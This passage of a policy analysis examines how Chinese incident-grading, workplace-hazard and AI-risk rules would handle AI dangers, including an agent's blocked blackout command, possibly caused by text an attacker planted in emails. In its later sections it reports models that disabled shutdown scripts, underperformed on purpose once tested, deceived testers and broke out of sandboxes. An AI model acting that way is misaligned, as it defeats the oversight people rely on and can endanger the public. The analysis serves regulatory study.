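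The argument is strongest in a version of Case B where an attacker planted text that the agent obeyed. The attacker has arguably already damaged the system, since a hijacked agent in a grid's control system is no longer working as its owner intended. That would satisfy the first half of the definition. The second half requires a bad effect on the state, society or the economy, which is harder to show when the power stayed on. A determined official could say that a hostile party's access to the grid's controls is itself such an effect, and then use the threat wording to call the incident particularly major.

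This argument is a stretch, though not an absurd one. It would not apply if the agent had simply misread an instruction, because nobody would have hijacked anything. Oddly, the same blocked command could therefore be graded particularly major or not count as an incident at all, depending on a cause that the operator might not discover for weeks.

### Models that nobody has released yet

Developers make many of these discoveries before they release a model. The Reporting Measures can still apply at that stage because they cover "network operators", meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. Zhong Lun notes that the Cybersecurity Law defines a network as any system of computers and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges or processes information. A cluster of machines for training a model easily fits this definition.

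Article 2 covers building networks as well as operating them. Yang adds that the Chinese wording extends to planning a network, deploying it and putting it into service. A laboratory in China that has never released a product is therefore very likely an operator, because it runs its own computers.

This covers the developer, but it doesn't help much with the model. The operator must report only harm to a network, a system or the data and applications in it, and a finding about what a model can do is not damage to the cluster running it. The researchers in Case C managed a cluster, and the vendors of the proprietary models had their own networks, but the experiment harmed none of these.

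The harm requirement is also harder to meet before a model is released. If a model in training deletes half of a laboratory's research data, the laboratory suffers damage, but no customers depend on the model yet, so there may be no harm to society or the economy. The deletion might still reach the threshold for direct losses if the data was expensive enough. Otherwise, the rules would allow the laboratory to keep an alarming accident private.

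### Luck, and what people learn from it

Suppose two cities' power grids use the same agent with the same flaw, and their operators make the same mistakes. In both cities, the agent issues a command that would cause a blackout. In the first, engineers happen to have disconnected the agent's control link for maintenance, so nothing happens and the operators have nothing to report. In the second, the link is live and 12 million people lose power, which is a particularly major incident.

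Case B differs from the lucky city because the grid operator installed the permission check on purpose and deserves some credit for it. Grading by consequences wrongly gives the lucky city the same credit.

People judge decisions in a similar way. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician goes ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies.

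The students rated the quality of the thinking behind each decision, from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). They knew the same odds as the physician, so the outcome gave them no more information about the decision. Their average rating was still 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

Seven pairs of cases differed only in whether the treatment worked. Across all of them, the successful version scored 0.70 points higher on average:

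| Result for each matched pair | Share of 140 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Higher rating for the success | 44.3% |
| Same rating for both | 46.4% |
| Higher rating for the failure | 9.3% |

The many equal ratings probably understate the bias. Each student saw both versions of a case, some way apart, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. But the students might have suspected, despite the instructions, that a physician knew something they didn't. Baron and Hershey could check this with the cases in which the patient made the decision, where the gap was smaller but still 0.48 points. However, when a physician ordered a worthless test before treating a foot infection, the students gave nearly the same rating whether or not the treatment worked.

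The original result came from only twenty students, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) replicated it with 692 people online. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. Ratings of successful and failed decisions differed by between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect for a psychology experiment. The difference appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

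An incident grade is not supposed to judge the operator's decisions, so an official could in principle give a blackout the top grade and still believe that the operator had chosen sensibly. But in practice the grade determines which events lead to a formal account of causes and responsibility, so when an operator avoids harm only by luck, its choices get no official scrutiny. Outcome bias also makes the operator less likely to scrutinise them itself.

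Research suggests that the scheme may do worse than ignore near-misses. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, failure or a near-miss, where only luck prevented failure. They rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both clearly higher than the one who failed.

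In a further experiment, Dillon and Tinsley had students make daily decisions about operating a vehicle. The students could consult estimates of wheel damage, and their payoffs depended on how they did. All of them saw data on past failures, but only some also read a paragraph about near-misses. Those who read it felt safer and chose the riskier option more often, although nothing in the paragraph made the vehicle safer.

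The effect seems to depend on how people see a near-miss. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people take more risks when they see a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Expertise may not be much protection. Dolan (2019), in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, reported that outcome bias could be distorting what pilots learn from their own close calls.

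A scheme that gives Case B no grade treats it as a disaster that did not occur. The grid's managers might then easily conclude that the permission check is excellent and that they can safely give the agent more to do.

Some simple arithmetic shows why this would be a mistake. Suppose the managers had expected the agent to issue such a command once in 1,000 days, and the check to miss one dangerous command in 100:

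expected blackouts per day = 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Then the agent issues the command in its first month. The managers should now suspect that such commands are more common than they thought, perhaps one in 100 days. The check has caught one command, but a check that misses one in 100 would nearly always do that, so its estimated failure rate should hardly move:

expected blackouts per day = 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

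With these invented numbers, the near-miss should make the managers think a blackout is ten times more likely than before. People in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments instead saw less risk after a near-miss.

None of these experiments involved Chinese officials or AI companies, and none tested whether an official grade changes how people see a near-miss. A grade probably has some effect, because it is one of the few signals managers get from outside their own organisation, but the size of that effect is unknown.

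### The case for counting only harm

The most obvious advantage of consequence-based grading is that officials can check harm after the fact. They can consult outage logs, count leaked records and have accountants add up losses. In Case A there was nothing comparable to check. Anthropic had full access to its own model and had tested it at length, but still had not determined whether it needed the stronger protections. An operator with four hours to choose a grade would probably do no better.

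Actual harm is also harder to dispute than potential harm. An operator that wanted a low grade for Case B could claim that a later barrier would have caught the command, or that engineers would have restored power within minutes, and disproving this would take a long investigation. People also dispute actual harm, particularly over economic losses and vague terms such as social harm, but investigators can usually settle these disputes by finding out what happened.

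Baron and Hershey also think, slightly surprisingly given their main result, that judging a decision by its outcome is often reasonable when the judge knows much less than the person who made it, especially if that person has a motive to hide what they knew. A regulator facing an AI company is in roughly this position. The regulator can infer from a blackout that something was probably wrong with the agent's controls, even if the operator insists that they were excellent.

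The inference is much weaker in the other direction, though. If a flawed agent has a 1 percent chance of causing a blackout in a given year, 99 out of 100 operators of such agents will finish the year without one. Their clean records provide almost no evidence about whether their controls are sound, and even less when the disaster is rarer.

Officials also have limited capacity to command emergency responses. The study in Case C raised concerns about more than half of its 21 models, or at least 11. If each finding were graded a relatively major incident, city officials would be directing 11 emergency responses at a laboratory, with no service to restore and nobody to rescue. After a few months they would probably stop reading the reports, including those about real blackouts.

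Prevention and monitoring are separate phases under the Emergency Response Law, so an ungraded discovery need not be ignored. The duty to fix vulnerabilities applies whether or not they have hurt anybody. Punishment also depends less on harm than it used to. Before January 2026, according to JETRO, regulators could fine an operator that neglected its basic security duties only if it refused to correct the problem or the neglect harmed cybersecurity. Now they can fine it for the violation alone, and harm raises the fine. In principle, regulators could therefore fine a grid operator for the weak controls behind a near-miss that it never had to report.

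These arguments support leaving Case C ungraded. The finding is tentative and concerns agents in general more than one dangerous system, and an emergency response would accomplish nothing. The arguments also mostly support the result in Case A. A regulator would have good reason to want to know that a widely used model might help with nerve agents, but the facts were still uncertain, and a few weeks' delay would do less damage than a wrong answer within four hours.

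They don't work nearly as well for Case B. Investigators can check the command in a log as easily as they can check an outage, and the grid's records show how many people the command would have cut off. The emergency also may not be over, because the agent is still connected, its operator doesn't yet know why it issued the command, and it could issue another one that the check doesn't catch. Within the hour, officials could usefully do things like get the agent disconnected and warn other grids that use the same one. The present rules give them no right to hear about it, which is a real fault in the scheme.

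## What can the standard's latent hazard category do?

The 2023 revision of the grading standard added the "latent hazard incident" (安全隐患事件) to its list of cyber incidents. The category seems to fit Case B, the blocked command to the power grid, but classifying the case this way would neither create a duty to report it nor raise its grade. Chinese workplace safety law is much stricter about hazards. It ranks them, requires businesses to report the worst ones, and allows managers to be imprisoned over some of them before anyone gets hurt.

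### Conditions and events

Clause 5.2.7 divides the category into three subclasses, which the standard's foreword lists as network vulnerabilities, configuration compliance defects, and other latent hazards. A vulnerability is an exploitable flaw, such as a bug that lets a stranger read a database. Judging by its name, a configuration compliance defect is a setting that breaks a security requirement, such as a factory password still enabled on a control system. The third subclass covers latent hazards that fit neither of the first two.

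Clause 5.2.8 covers abnormal behaviour, including abnormal access, abnormal traffic and anything similar. Three thousand failed logins at four in the morning would presumably count, even if the intruder never got in.

A latent hazard is a condition that can last for years, while abnormal behaviour happens at a particular time. In Case B, the agent's brief command was abnormal behaviour, and whatever made the agent issue it is a latent hazard that remains afterwards. The choice of category could therefore affect what the grid operator does. The operator might reasonably close a file on a blocked command the same day, but a file on the hazard should stay open until engineers have found and fixed the cause.

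(An agent's bad command might also fit the category for improper operation, which has a subclass for honest mistakes, though the drafters presumably had human staff in mind.)

### An incident without harm

The latent hazard category conflicts with the standard's own definition of an incident, which requires harm. The Reporting Measures do not have this conflict because they mention hazards only as causes of incidents.

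Limiting the category to flaws that have already caused harm, to try to reconcile the two, would make it almost redundant. *政务部门信息安全应急预案编制指南* (2025), a draft Beijing standard on emergency plans for government departments, reproduces the full list of subclasses. The list includes the exploitation of a vulnerability as a kind of cyberattack, and has separate subclasses for data leaks, equipment failures and operating mistakes. Once a flaw has done damage, one of these will nearly always describe the event better.

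A likelier explanation is that the drafters used two definitions of an incident, both of which appear in the Beijing draft. A "cybersecurity incident" must have done harm, but an "information security incident" need only involve possible harm to an organisation's assets or operations. The wider definition comes from GB/T 25069-2022, the glossary that users of the grading standard have to apply alongside it. Hazards count as incidents under this definition, which also suits the standard's stated uses. These include monitoring and early warning as well as emergency response.

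None of this helps with reporting, because the Reporting Measures contain only the narrow definition. If the CAC wanted latent hazards reported, it could probably achieve most of that by adding "may cause" to Article 12, wording the National Emergency Response Plan already uses.

### Which grades a hazard can get

Appendix A of the grading standard relates the categories of incident to the four grades. The foreword does not list the grades that the appendix allows for latent hazards, but the appendix would not settle a hazard's grade even if it did, because it is only "informative". In a Chinese standard, an informative appendix offers explanation or examples, while a normative one contains requirements. The normative appendix in this standard is B, which gives the categories their codes. An official grading a hazard still has to use the three factors, and under those a hazard that has not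 caused harm can be graded "general" at most.

The Beijing draft supports the same conclusion. Its model plan for an unnamed city bureau lists incidents that the bureau should grade as general. One is a break-in where the attacker has planted a Trojan or a backdoor (a hidden way back into the system) and left a "serious" latent hazard. The list also includes a leak of fewer than 1 million people's personal information and an outage of up to 30 minutes at a system on level three of the protection scheme. The backdoor could turn out far worse than either, depending on what the attacker does next. But even the backdoor case is not purely a hazard, because someone has already broken in.

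Even a general grade, the lowest, triggers a response under that plan, though. The bureau's response team goes on 24-hour call. It must find out whether other systems are affected, trace the cause, remove the hazard and inform the city's information security authority. An evaluation goes to the bureau's leaders within 20 days, and the lessons are added to a library of cases. The Reporting Measures require none of this from the grid operator in Case B. If the operator's own emergency plan worked like the Beijing one and counted hazards as incidents, even a general grade would lead to an investigation of the agent.

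Chinese hospitals have a scale that deals with hazards more neatly. *医疗质量安全不良事件分级分类标准*, which Fujian province's health commission published, sorts medical incidents into four classes:

| Class | What has happened |
|---|---|
| I (warning event) | A patient has died |
| II (event with consequences) | A patient has suffered harm |
| III (event without consequences) | Something went wrong, but no patient suffered harm |
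| IV (hazard event) | Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the surroundings or conditions could lead to it |

Class III has three levels. At the lowest, the error never reached a patient. At the middle level, it reached a patient but had no effect. At the highest, staff had to monitor or treat the patient to prevent harm. If a nurse notices the wrong drug on the trolley, that is a class III event, and by analogy the grid operator's case would be too. Cases A and C would be class IV.

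The hospital scale therefore counts hazards as events and separates them from near-misses, which the cyber standard does not do. But it puts every hazard in the lowest class, class IV, however bad the result could be. A loose handrail gets the same grade as an oxygen supply that might fail across a whole hospital.

### Subclasses for AI

TC260 probably kept the latent hazard category in its AI emergency guide, since the guide takes its categories from the grading standard. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, and MLex mention only examples of other kinds, such as tampered models. A backdoor in a tampered model may stay inactive for months, but the standard counts planting it as an attack. None of the examples concerns a danger in the model itself, like those in Cases A and C.

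For now such cases would have to go under "other latent hazards", which is legitimate but not very useful. A regulator who wanted to know how many developers had found signs of weapons skills would have to read every report in that category. The introduction lists collecting, analysing and sharing incident data among the standard's purposes, and these work much better when similar cases have the same label.

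A few AI subclasses could supply the labels:

| Possible subclass | What would belong in it | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability finding | Test evidence that a model can, or may be able to, help cause serious harm | A |
| Failed safeguard | A barrier that did not stop what it should have stopped | B, with some strain |
| Evidence of misalignment | Signs that a model tends to act against its developers' or users' intentions | C, tentatively |

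Case A fits easily, because the words "may be able to" cover Anthropic's uncertainty about Opus 4. The subclass would also cover findings Chinese testers have already made. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues describe a November 2025 report in which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, tested 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and judged two of them high-risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could use the models to produce complete attack code. The rules would have to settle who reports a danger when, as here, an outsider finds it in another organization's model.

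They would also have to decide how strong a finding must be to qualify, since almost any capable model can answer some chemistry questions. The Shanghai laboratory behind Case C has published a framework with Concordia AI that uses "yellow lines" as early warnings of dangerous capabilities. Crossing one would be a reasonable requirement for inclusion in the category.

Case B is harder to place. The permission check worked, so the safeguard that failed must have come earlier, and the operator does not yet know which one it was. If an attacker planted text for the agent to find, whatever should have screened the agent's inputs failed. If the agent misread an instruction, the fault lies in its training or in the instruction. If it was pursuing an aim of its own, the case belongs under misalignment. The operator would have to pick a provisional subclass and correct it weeks later. A subclass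 for near-misses, like the one the hospitals use, would suit the case better, because the operator knows on the first day that a barrier stopped a dangerous command.

Case C belongs under misalignment only tentatively, since the agents may merely have been overzealous. A record of it would still help investigators know where to look if the same models later did something similar on a live system. At the moment, such results can easily go unrecorded. According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but did not make the evaluations public. A subclass would provide a place to record such results, though it could not make anyone submit them.

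Adding the subclasses would not be difficult. Revising the national standard would be slow, since its first revision took 16 years. TC260 could instead put them in its AI emergency guide, which went from public consultation to adoption in about nine months, by Digital Policy Alert's dates. Individual departments could also add them, since the Beijing draft lets each one merge or refine the standard's categories to suit its own work. But if every department did this separately, the labels would soon stop matching.

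### Why a label is not enough

A category identifies the kind of problem, and the grade is supposed to show how serious it is. A flaw in a staff canteen's menu page and a flaw in a power station's controls are both network vulnerabilities. China therefore has separate rules for scoring the severity of such flaws, but the AI subclasses would come with no scores.

A regulator's register of every AI hazard mentioned so far would have at least 15 entries: Opus 4, the two high-risk code models, at least 11 models from the Shanghai study, and the blocked command to the grid. Only the blocked command calls for action within the hour. The labels would help an official who already suspected this, since a near-miss generally deserves attention before a test result. But that is only a rule of thumb, and it would rank a near-miss at a shop's chatbot above a model that could design a pathogen.

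The labels could include severity, such as a "serious dangerous-capability finding" and an "ordinary" one. Those labels would in effect be grades, and someone would still have to decide what counts as serious. Chinese regulators have made similar distinctions for years in factories, on roads and in mines.

### How workplace safety law ranks hazards

Article 41 of the Work Safety Law, as amended in 2021, requires businesses to look for accident hazards, remove them, keep truthful records and tell their workers what they found. Businesses must also report to the safety regulator on how they are dealing with any "major" hazard.

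Rules from 2007 define a major accident hazard (重大事故隐患) by how dangerous it is and how hard it is to fix. Either the business must stop some or all of its work for a while to remove the hazard, or outside factors make it hard for the business to remove the hazard alone. A general hazard is less dangerous and can be fixed easily as soon as it is found. The definition requires neither an estimate of probability nor an accident to have happened.

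Few factory managers could apply such a definition consistently, so the law requires ministries to write detailed criteria for their own sectors. 普陀区安全生产委员会办公室's *51个行业领域重大事故隐患判定标准和重点检查事项汇编* (2024), a collection from the work safety office of Putuo district in Shanghai, lists 51 sets of criteria and inspection guides, including ones for coal mines, fireworks, nursing homes, grain stores, fishing boats and museums. The ones for police detention facilities and for hazardous chemicals in the defence industry are classified. Parts of an AI list could presumably be classified too, which might be sensible if its entries described how to get weapons advice out of a model.

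The road rules in the collection show what an entry looks like. Traffic police must look out for sharp bends where the signs, markings or protective barriers are badly damaged or missing. An appendix defines "sharp" by the radius of the curve. On a road designed for 80 km/h, a bend with a radius under 400 metres can count as sharp; at 60 km/h the figure is 200 metres. An officer can check the radius and the state of the signs, markings and barriers with a map and a visit, without estimating how many cars will leave the road.

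Another entry comes from an environmental guide for factories. Many plants have an emergency pond to catch chemicals and firefighting water after an accident. If the plant uses the pond for something else in normal times, inspectors check that it has a way of emptying it quickly. The inspection form then asks what harm the defect could cause, how high the hazard ranks and by when the plant will fix it. The company writes its own rules for the ranking, but every major hazard needs a plan for its removal. (Both documents use slightly different terms from the "major accident hazard" of the 2007 rules, though the Putuo office files them under that heading.)

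The road rules also set out what happens after someone finds a hazard. The police report it in writing to the local government, with copies to the transport and emergency departments and the road's owner. The government can put a difficult case under formal supervision, and a higher level of government can take over if the local budget can't cover the repair. The police then check on progress, remind anyone who is late, and can publicise the danger. Their hazard work counts in their performance reviews.

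Even these rules use past harm to rank hazards where there are enough accidents to count. They sort accident-prone stretches of road into three classes by what happened there in the past three years. A single crash that killed five people puts a stretch in the top class if the road played a part, and the province then oversees the police work there. The city oversees stretches in the middle class, and the county oversees those in the lowest. This is sensible for roads, where small accidents usually come before big ones, but would be less so for an AI model that might help with nerve agents, because there may be no small accidents to learn from.

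### Prison before the accident

The strongest part of the system is in the Criminal Law. Since March 2021, Article 134-1 has made it an offence to create a real danger of a major fatal accident, or something equally serious, in certain ways, even if no accident happens. The maximum sentence is one year in prison. Managers commit the offence if they switch off or destroy alarms and other safety equipment, falsify the equipment's data, or defy a lawful order to stop work or fix a major accident hazard. The article also covers high-risk work, such as mining, done without the necessary approval.

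Having a major hazard is not in itself a crime under this article. The business usually has to do something worse, such as disabling a protection or ignoring an order. A manager who finds a hazard and fixes it has committed no offence, which partly answers the worry that penalties would deter people from looking for hazards. It is unclear how much this reassures managers in practice.

A version of Case B shows how this might carry over. Suppose the grid's engineers had found the permission check too slow and switched it off, and the agent had done nothing harmful that week. There would be nothing to report under the cyber rules. But a prosecutor might already be able to argue that the engineers had disabled protective equipment and put lives at risk, because a power company has safety duties like any other business. The argument would depend on whether a software check counts as protective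 equipment, and a court might well decide that it doesn't.

The Putuo collection also includes the National Energy Administration's criteria for major hazards in the power sector, a document of about two pages. The Administration could add an entry on AI agents to these criteria without changing the cyber rules. The grid operator would then have to report certain weaknesses, but this duty would apply only in the power sector.

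### Does it work, and what does a list miss?

There is little evidence that ranking hazards prevents accidents. According to the drafting notes for a planned revision of the national criteria for major fire hazards (*重大火灾隐患判定规则*, 2024), the 2017 version helped fire services, organisations and individuals find hazards and fix them. The notes come from the group revising the standard and give no figures, so the claim is weak evidence. A fall in fires would not prove much either, because building codes, wiring and inspections change at the same time.

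The drafters' criticisms are more informative, since officials seldom volunteer them. By 2024, new mandatory building codes had changed some of the technical requirements behind the old criteria. The drafters also thought the criteria should reflect the causes of recent serious fires. The standard did not adequately cover what should happen after someone identifies a hazard, so the revision had to add a way of supervising repairs.

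The point about recent fires supports the most common objection to checklists, that they catch only known dangers. Some of the causes became candidates for the list only after people had died. The criteria were also seven years old by then, which is tolerable for buildings but very old for AI. A list of AI hazards from 2018 would probably have had nothing on agents that run control systems, let alone on agents that copy themselves when someone tries to shut them down.

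Regulators can partly answer the objection with a catch-all category. The road rules tell police to deal with any hazard that members of the public or other departments think clearly endangers traffic, whether or not the appendix describes it. "Other latent hazards" could serve the same purpose in the cyber standard. But a catch-all requires the judgement that the list was meant to replace, and a company facing a deadline will tend to decide that its unusual case does not qualify.

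A better answer is to write entries about missing barriers. A guardrail on a sharp bend protects a driver who is drunk, asleep or swerving to avoid a deer, and the inspector does not need to know which it will be. An entry could similarly read: "An AI agent can cut power to the public, and only one independent check can stop it." This entry would apply regardless of why the agent issued the command. The grid operator in Case B would then have had a major hazard from the day it connected the agent, before anything went wrong.

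Entries of this kind would treat the other cases leniently. One entry might cover a publicly released model that lacks extra protections and whose developer cannot show that it is safely below a weapons threshold. Opus 4 would pass because Anthropic had applied those protections, but the same model would fail if a developer released it without them. The agents in Case C would also pass because they ran in an isolated environment. Their tendency to make too many copies would become a major hazard only if someone gave them a live cluster with no limit on copies.

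This works only where people know which barrier to look for. Nobody would have thought to ask for a limit on copies before seeing an agent make too many, so the list would still depend on tests like the one in Shanghai and on testers reporting what they find to whoever writes it.

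## Which Chinese rules already grade danger before harm occurs?

Chinese workplace safety inspectors rank dangers before anyone gets hurt. Other officials score software flaws that nobody has exploited and issue coloured warnings about cyber incidents that may occur, and TC260 is drafting five levels of risk for AI applications. These schemes grade different things (a flaw, a forecast, an application or a model), and this largely determines which of the three cases they can handle.

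### Software flaws

The Standardization Administration of PRC's *Guidelines for categorization and classification of cybersecurity vulnerability* (GB/T 30279-2020) grades a flaw by its potential harm, whether or not anyone has exploited it. A flaw in a power station's controls would usually get a very different score from a flaw in a canteen's menu page, although the incident standard gives both the same label.

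The person doing the scoring looks at three groups of factors:

- Exploitability is how easily an attacker could use the flaw. It depends on things like whether the attacker can reach the system over a network, needs an account on it, or needs someone else to click on something.
- Influence is how much damage the attacker could do to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of the system and its data.
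- Environment covers the setting: how much an attack would cost at present, how hard the flaw is to repair and how widely it would be felt.

The scorer assigns a value to each factor by hand, turns each group into a level (the environment levels run from 1 to 9), and then looks up the result in tables:

technical grade = T(exploitability, influence)

comprehensive grade = C(technical grade, environment)

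T and C stand for the tables. The technical grade describes the flaw in a particular product, while the comprehensive grade also reflects where somebody has installed it. Both use the same four levels:

| Level | What the flaw could do to its target |
|---|---|
| Ultra-critical | Easily cause particularly serious consequences |
| High-critical | Easily cause serious consequences |
| Medium-critical | Cause ordinary consequences, or serious ones with more difficulty |
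| Low-critical | Cause mild consequences, or worse ones only with considerable difficulty |

In the version of Case B where an attacker plants text for the grid's agent, suppose the agent reads incoming maintenance emails and sometimes mistakes their contents for orders. An attacker would need only the email address, and a successful attack would cut power to 12 million people. If nothing else prevented the attack, the flaw would be ultra-critical because it would easily cause particularly serious consequences.

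Now suppose the agent reads only notes that staff type at a terminal in a locked control room. The blackout would be just as bad, but the attacker would have to get into the room, so the grade should fall to high- or medium-critical. The short definitions don't cover a flaw that is hard to exploit but has particularly serious consequences, so the scorer would need the tables. The permission check also makes the flaw harder to exploit. A scorer who trusted it completely might choose a low grade, which would be a mistake if the check had been tested against only one dangerous command.

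The scorer rates exploitability instead of estimating the probability of an attack, which is much harder to check. An engineer can find out in an afternoon whether an attacker needs a password, but has no way to know how many attackers will try next year. This works well for software and could work for some AI hazards, particularly those where the danger comes from an attacker.

It works less well where there is no attacker. If the agent in Case B misread an instruction, nobody exploited anything, and the flaw would probably fall under the standard's catch-all type, "others". Case A doesn't fit at all, because the scorer measures damage to the target, and a chatbot that explains nerve agents does no damage to its own servers. The nearest type for Case C is "resource management errors", which means mismanagement of memory, disk space, processor time and so on. That fairly describes an agent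 that starts too many copies of a service, but it doesn't capture why the case was worrying.

The standard is only recommended, although separate rules require companies to report certain flaws.

### Coloured warnings

A flaw can sit in a system for years. When officials think that a cyber incident is close, they can issue a warning under the National Cybersecurity Incident Emergency Plan, which the CAC published in 2017. The colour depends on the grade of the incident that has occurred or may occur:

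| Colour | Grade of the incident | Who can issue the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Particularly major | The national cybersecurity emergency office, which sits within the CAC |
| Orange | Major | A province or central department, for its own area or sector |
| Yellow | Relatively major | A province or central department, for its own area or sector |
| Blue | General | A province or central department, for its own area or sector |

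The national office also handles warnings that involve several provinces, departments or industries. A warning includes the type of incident, the area it may affect, the precautions to take and the deadline for taking them.

The plan therefore already uses incident grades to look ahead:

colour = grade of the incident that may follow

Likelihood enters the grading only through the word "may". Officials have to decide whether an incident is likely enough to deserve a warning, but after that, a 10 percent chance of a blackout gets the same colour as a 90 percent chance of the same blackout. This is crude, but it spares officials from having to estimate the probability more precisely within an hour.

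Case B could get a red warning because the agent might repeat its command, or issue a similar one at another grid, and a blackout affecting 12 million people would be particularly major. The warning would let other operators disconnect their agents before finding out whether their own permission checks worked. However, officials would first need to know about the blocked command. The plan tells provinces and departments to pass on news of possible major incidents, but the Reporting Measures do not require the grid operator to report the blocked command.

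The warning colours fit the other cases poorly. Under the plan, a cyber incident has to harm networks, systems or data, but a nerve agent attack planned with a chatbot's help would harm people without affecting the network. Case C could justify a warning only if officials expected the agents to overwhelm a live service, and a laboratory study of excessive copying is weak evidence for that.

But Chinese officials have already warned about the dangers of one AI agent, OpenClaw. The open-source agent spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. As Zhang, Kodama and colleagues recount, the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database in February that OpenClaw could take unauthorised actions because of misleading instructions, bad configuration or a malicious takeover. In March the national computer emergency team, CNCERT, added that the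 agent might misunderstand a user and delete emails or "core production data". Regulators also restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies.

These dangers resemble the possible causes of Case B. The officials warned about what the agent might do without first needing a tally of losses. They seem quite willing to act on such information, which suggests that the obstacle in Case B is getting it to them.

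### Data incidents at banks

China's financial regulator allows a forecast to raise the grade of an incident that has already begun. Its 2024 data security rules bind banks and insurers. Their annex on grading, *数据安全事件分级*, starts with what has happened to the data. If someone leaks, damages, or illegally obtains or uses core data, the incident is graded particularly major regardless of what follows.

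For sensitive data, the grade depends on an incident's consequences, including some that are only possible. An incident is major if it seriously threatens several institutions and may interrupt business across a region, or if it seriously harms the public and may lead to widespread complaints or mass protests. An incident can be relatively major because it may cause an organisation large losses or lead to a serious failure of a bank's own systems.

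Suppose a thief copies sensitive records from a company that processes payments for five banks, and the records would help an intruder stop transfers across a province. Under the annex, the banks' regulator could grade the theft as major before any transfer fails.

The word "may" (可能) appears in the criteria for the two middle grades but not in those for the top one. A leak of sensitive data generally counts as particularly major only if it has actually caused harm such as enormous losses or serious unrest, although a particularly serious "threat" to core business is also enough. The regulator may have wanted firmer evidence before declaring the worst kind of emergency, or the drafters may just have been inconsistent.

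None of the three cases qualifies, because nobody leaked, damaged or misused any data. But the annex is the closest precedent in China for a mixed approach, in which a confirmed event triggers grading and a forecast helps set the grade. Regulators could grade near-misses the same way if they let a blocked command trigger grading. Cases A and C would be harder to grade this way because they involve no comparable event.

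### Risk levels for AI

TC260 has been developing risk levels for AI itself. The first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024, introduced only the idea of grading AI systems. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, summarizes version 2.0 (September 2025) in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. According to that summary, the new version grades AI risk by the system's use scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use. SESEC translates the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

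The Framework's important addition is level of intelligence. Severity under the incident rules depends on how many people use a service and how badly they would suffer if it stopped, but not on how capable the model is. Under the Framework, two chatbots with the same number of users could get different levels because one is much better at chemistry. Scale can still hide a danger, because a small laboratory with a very dangerous model would score high on intelligence but low on scale, and the three factors alone do not determine which level it should get.

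The Framework covers the kinds of hazard in all three cases. For Case A, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues cite a Carnegie Endowment analysis that interprets version 2.0 as official recognition that models inevitably absorb knowledge with both peaceful and dangerous uses. The analysis quotes TC260's concern about losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. TC260 prepared it under the CAC's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), an announcement on the website of the state news agency Xinhua. The new version keeps the three grading factors and covers agents in much more detail. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists agents with excessive permissions, agents that misunderstand what someone wants, and agents whose goals an attacker has hijacked. Each is a plausible cause of the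 command in Case B.

The new version is especially useful for Case C. TC260 describes models that take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, or hide what they can do. It cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down, and of others that deliberately performed worse once they noticed a test. Some models broke out of their isolated environment and into real systems while trying to improve their test scores. The isolation that kept Case C harmless is therefore less reassuring than it looked in 2025.

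The levels also become less reliable if a model hides its abilities by performing badly on purpose, because testers will rate its intelligence too low. This error is most likely for the models that regulators most need to rate correctly.

The Framework is not binding. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview by the state broadcaster, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Wen adds that companies may gain customers' trust by following it, which is a weaker incentive than a fine.

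### How the 2026 drafts use the levels

TC260 began turning the levels into practical instructions in January 2026, with a draft guide called *人工智能应用安全指引 总则*. An organisation planning an AI application would identify the dangers using Framework 2.0, then choose one of the five levels according to the scenario and the level of intelligence. It would also assess how mature each developer's and operator's safety work was. The two results have to satisfy a simple condition:

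maturity of every developer and operator ≥ risk level of the application

If a power company plans a level-four agent but its safety maturity is at level two, it has to improve or hand the job to someone else. A forward-looking level can therefore keep an unprepared operator away from a dangerous application, which an incident grade can't do. Under the draft, planners should also provide for immediate human takeover, a return to an earlier version, and emergency shutdown.

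A draft national standard then supplied a method for choosing the level. Mok (2026), in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications (Draft for Comments)*, gives its date of issue as 15 July 2026. According to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* (2026), a consultancy's summary, the assessor first classifies the application by its scenario, its capabilities and its task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously. The assessor then considers how probable each risk is and how severe its effects would be. The strictest result applies to the whole application, so the method is roughly:

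level = max over all risks of f(probability, severity)

An appendix lists risks in five areas: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and its knock-on effects, and ethics. Suppose an assessor finds that the grid's agent has a low risk of producing offensive text, a general risk of leaking staff emails and a major risk of causing a blackout. The agent is then a major-risk application, despite the lower ratings for the other two risks.

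This method shares a weakness with other methods that rely on probability. The assessor can look up how many people the grid serves, but has very little evidence for estimating how often the agent will issue a disastrous command.

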